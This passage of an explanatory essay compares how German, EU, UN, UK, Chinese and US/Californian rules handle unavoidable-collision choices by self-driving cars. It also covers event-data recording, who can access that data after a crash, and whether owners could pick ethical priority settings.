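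The ban on using personal characteristics also leaves some choices unresolved. If a car must hit either an eight-year-old or an eighty-year-old, the Act forbids it to choose by age but gives it no other way to choose. A manufacturer might have the car compare the injuries each impact would cause. But old people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a planner that estimated injuries accurately enough would still be using age.

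Section 1e doesn't set a tolerance for tiny differences in risk, such as the slightly higher chance of killing someone at 50 km/h than at 49, so manufacturers have to choose one themselves.

The Act ranks commands more clearly. A technical supervisor, who monitors the vehicle remotely, can tell it to make a particular manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and stop safely. This is close to Asimov's ranking of harm above obedience. Passengers can switch off the self-driving function at any time, which also makes the vehicle stop safely. Police, military, fire and rescue vehicles may depart from the technical requirements when their official duties require it, as long as public safety is given due consideration.

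### The European Union's rules on collisions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles across the EU. Like section 1e, it gives human life the highest priority and bans weighing lives by personal characteristics. It adds a rule, absent from section 1e, that the vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside.

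This rules out a car that puts its passengers first, but not one that treats everyone equally or puts outsiders first. On the smooth version of Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob, it would allow only settings up to 0.5, where passenger and pedestrian count equally.

Under the regulation, the strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. In car parks, special attention must go to avoiding pedestrians, "in particular" children and prams. A vehicle may therefore need to recognise a child so that it can drive more carefully, but it must not use that information to choose between the child and an adult.

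Some of the EU's priorities are in the technical numbers. When someone cuts in front of a vehicle, the vehicle must avoid a collision if it has enough warning. The required warning times match this formula:

minimum warning time = v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is how hard the vehicle can brake, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a difference of 50 km/h, this gives:

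| Passengers | What cuts in | Assumed braking | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belted | Car or cyclist | 6 m/s² | 1.4 seconds |
| Standing | Car | 2.4 m/s² | 3.1 seconds |
| Standing | Cyclist | 6 m/s² | 1.3 seconds |

With two seconds' warning, a shuttle with standing passengers must avoid a cyclist but not necessarily a car. Braking hard could throw the passengers to the floor, and the regulation requires the shuttle to take that risk to protect a cyclist but not to protect people in a car. Its numerical requirements therefore contain a priority ordering, although anyone searching the regulation for ethical rules would probably miss it.

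*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the ones on unavoidable harm. It added requirements for valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in its path. A car that is slow enough to stop doesn't have to choose whom to hit. The German commission's rule 5 takes the same approach of avoiding such choices, though this is much harder on a main road.

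### Safety cases and the United Nations regulation

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the maker must show that its vehicle doesn't increase the risk to passengers and other road users compared with a manually driven one. The European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although makers can justify another measure. For 1,500 shuttles each running ten hours a day, the target would allow about one death every two years, but it doesn't determine who bears that risk.

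The United Nations has similar rules on the way. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026, but as of early December they are not yet binding. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the relevant agreement that the draft, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. The regulation won't bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it yet.

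There is a parallel text for countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it would require a safety case, a safety management system within the company, monitoring once the vehicle is in use, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central standard is that a vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is less specific about unavoidable collisions than the EU's rules. People with half a second to react don't follow a consistent ranking of outcomes, so comparing a car with a careful driver doesn't settle whether it should steer towards a cyclist or a bus stop.

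### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write and lay before Parliament. Officials will use the statement to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under the Act, ministers must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

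The government collected evidence for the statement in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act's two aims do not rank passengers against pedestrians. In a hypothetical city where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 100 to 60 but pedestrian deaths rose from 25 to 30, the roads would be safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians. Ministers could prevent this by including a principle on how vehicles distribute risk, like the EU's rule on people outside the vehicle.

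The Act is stronger on investigation. It provides for inspectors who, after an incident, can enter premises, examine evidence and require people to hand over information. Their job is to find causes and ways to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. Companies also commit an offence if they give the authorities false information about a vehicle's safety or withhold information they should have provided. Inspectors could use their powers to find out how a car ranked two manoeuvres, if the company had kept a record of the ranking.

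### China

On 23 July 2025, China's science ministry released an ethics guideline for developers, manufacturers and users of driving automation. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that the guideline puts the safety of life first and states that vehicles should minimise harm to humans in unavoidable accidents. Like Germany's rules, the guideline would have the car hit the parked cars instead of the fallen cyclist. In the bus stop case, "minimise harm" could again support either answer.

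The guideline divides responsibility by the standard levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the vehicle does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and below | Assists a human driver | The driver |
| 3 and 4 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Driver, developer or manufacturer, depending on the situation |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Generally the driving system, with a person stepping in for special situations |

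The entry for level 5 is odd, because a driving system can't pay compensation or go to prison. The ministry's guidelines for intelligent robots, issued 16 months later, make more sense because they leave final responsibility with humans. The driving guideline also covers discrimination by algorithms and whether people can interpret them, but it is only ethical guidance for the industry, whereas a vehicle that fails the EU's approval rules can't be sold.

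### The United States and California

American makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve a model before it goes on sale. None of those standards ranks the people a car might hit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration came closest to addressing the issue in 2016, when it included ethics among 15 topics for makers to assess in its voluntary guidance. The agency recommended that makers develop their methods for resolving conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. It dropped ethics from the guidance a year later.

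The agency can still order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, and companies must report serious crashes that involve automated driving. A car programmed to sacrifice pedestrians might well count as defective, but the agency would first have to discover the programming, probably after someone had died.

States control whether and how driverless cars operate on their roads. In California, a maker needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and another for public use, and a robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. These rules cover safety, insurance, reporting and dealings with the police. California doesn't tell makers whether to prioritize passengers over pedestrians.

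### What the recorders keep

Regulation 2022/1426 requires a vehicle to record certain events, such as the start of emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures, and lane changes shortly before an emergency. Each entry includes the time, the place, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The European Commission recommends that the vehicle have room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, before new entries replace the oldest.

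If the car with weak brakes steered towards the cyclist, its record might look like this:

```
08:14:07  emergency manoeuvre started   reason: brake failure
08:14:08  lane crossing started         reason: obstacle ahead
08:14:09  collision detected
software  version 7.2
```

The record the EU requires is useful evidence of what happened, and the software version lets investigators rerun the scene in a simulator. But it doesn't have to include rejected paths or predicted risks, so investigators can't tell from the required data whether the car compared 0.15 expected deaths with 0.20 or never detected the people at the bus stop.

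German law adds 13 kinds of data, including speed, acceleration, weather and commands from outside. The owner must store them after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. California requires a separate recorder that saves the self-driving system's sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Sensor data would at least show whether the bus stop was in view. The UN regulation also covers data storage, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* predicts that it will give public bodies better access to data from vehicles in use.

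### What authorities, passengers and victims can see

In the EU, makers of self-driving vehicles give the approval authority a description of the vehicle's functions and control strategies, including how each input affects its behaviour. A further analysis covers how the vehicle decides on emergency manoeuvres. The maker can keep this analysis confidential on its own premises, where the authority may inspect it. As a result, the documents most likely to reveal the vehicle's full priority ordering are available to the fewest people.

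Owners get an operating manual on what the vehicle does, its limits and what to do when it fails. The manual doesn't have to explain whom the vehicle would protect. For someone the vehicle injures, access depends on where the crash happens:

| Place | Authority | Owner | Injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Description of functions, and confidential analysis on site | Operating manual | Recorded data, if EU or national law gives access |
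| Germany | Stored data, and proof of how the maker assessed risks | Manual and privacy settings | Stored data needed for a legal claim |
| California | Permit documents and crash reports | Written notice of what data the car collects | Published crash reports, and evidence through a court |

Germany's rule for injured people is the most useful of these. Under the text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes, they can demand the stored data directly from the vehicle's owner if they need it to make a claim. But the 13 kinds of data don't include rejected manoeuvres, so the cyclist could find out how fast the car was going without learning why it steered towards her.

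A person injured by a self-driving vehicle may get compensation without learning why the vehicle acted as it did. In Germany, the owner of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless, and in Great Britain the insurer pays first when an insured car was driving itself. This helps victims because they don't have to prove that the software made a mistake, but it also means that fewer cases will force a company to explain its priorities in court.

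### Could an owner set the priorities?

German law does guarantee owners one kind of setting. The maker must let them choose how the vehicle stores and transmits data from self-driving, and must explain the privacy options in plain language. The owner still has to store the data that the law requires. None of the vehicle rules described here gives owners a similar right to decide whom the car protects, and none bans ethics settings as such. Their effect on a menu depends on what each option does:

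| Option | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | German section 1e | US federal and California vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put passengers' lives first | Forbidden | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Spare younger people first | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Minimise expected deaths, or the highest individual risk | Left open | Left open | Not addressed |
| Leave more room for cyclists than the law requires | Allowed if the vehicle stays safe | Allowed if the vehicle stays safe | Allowed if the vehicle stays safe |

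A German car can qualify through a national permit or EU approval, so the gap in the first row matters mainly for cars with a national permit. In the UK, the answers will depend partly on the statement of safety principles. China's guideline would discourage any option that increased harm to people.

Even where the law allows an option, a maker in the EU couldn't add it to a menu of settings without involving the approval authority. The menu would change the vehicle's control strategy, so the maker would have to describe it in the approval documents and show that the vehicle was safe at every setting. A maker might reasonably decide that one fixed setting is cheaper.

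If the law lets owners choose between minimising expected deaths and minimising the highest individual risk, a company that owns robotaxis could make that choice for thousands of cars at once. Regular passengers and nearby cyclists might never find out which option the company chose.
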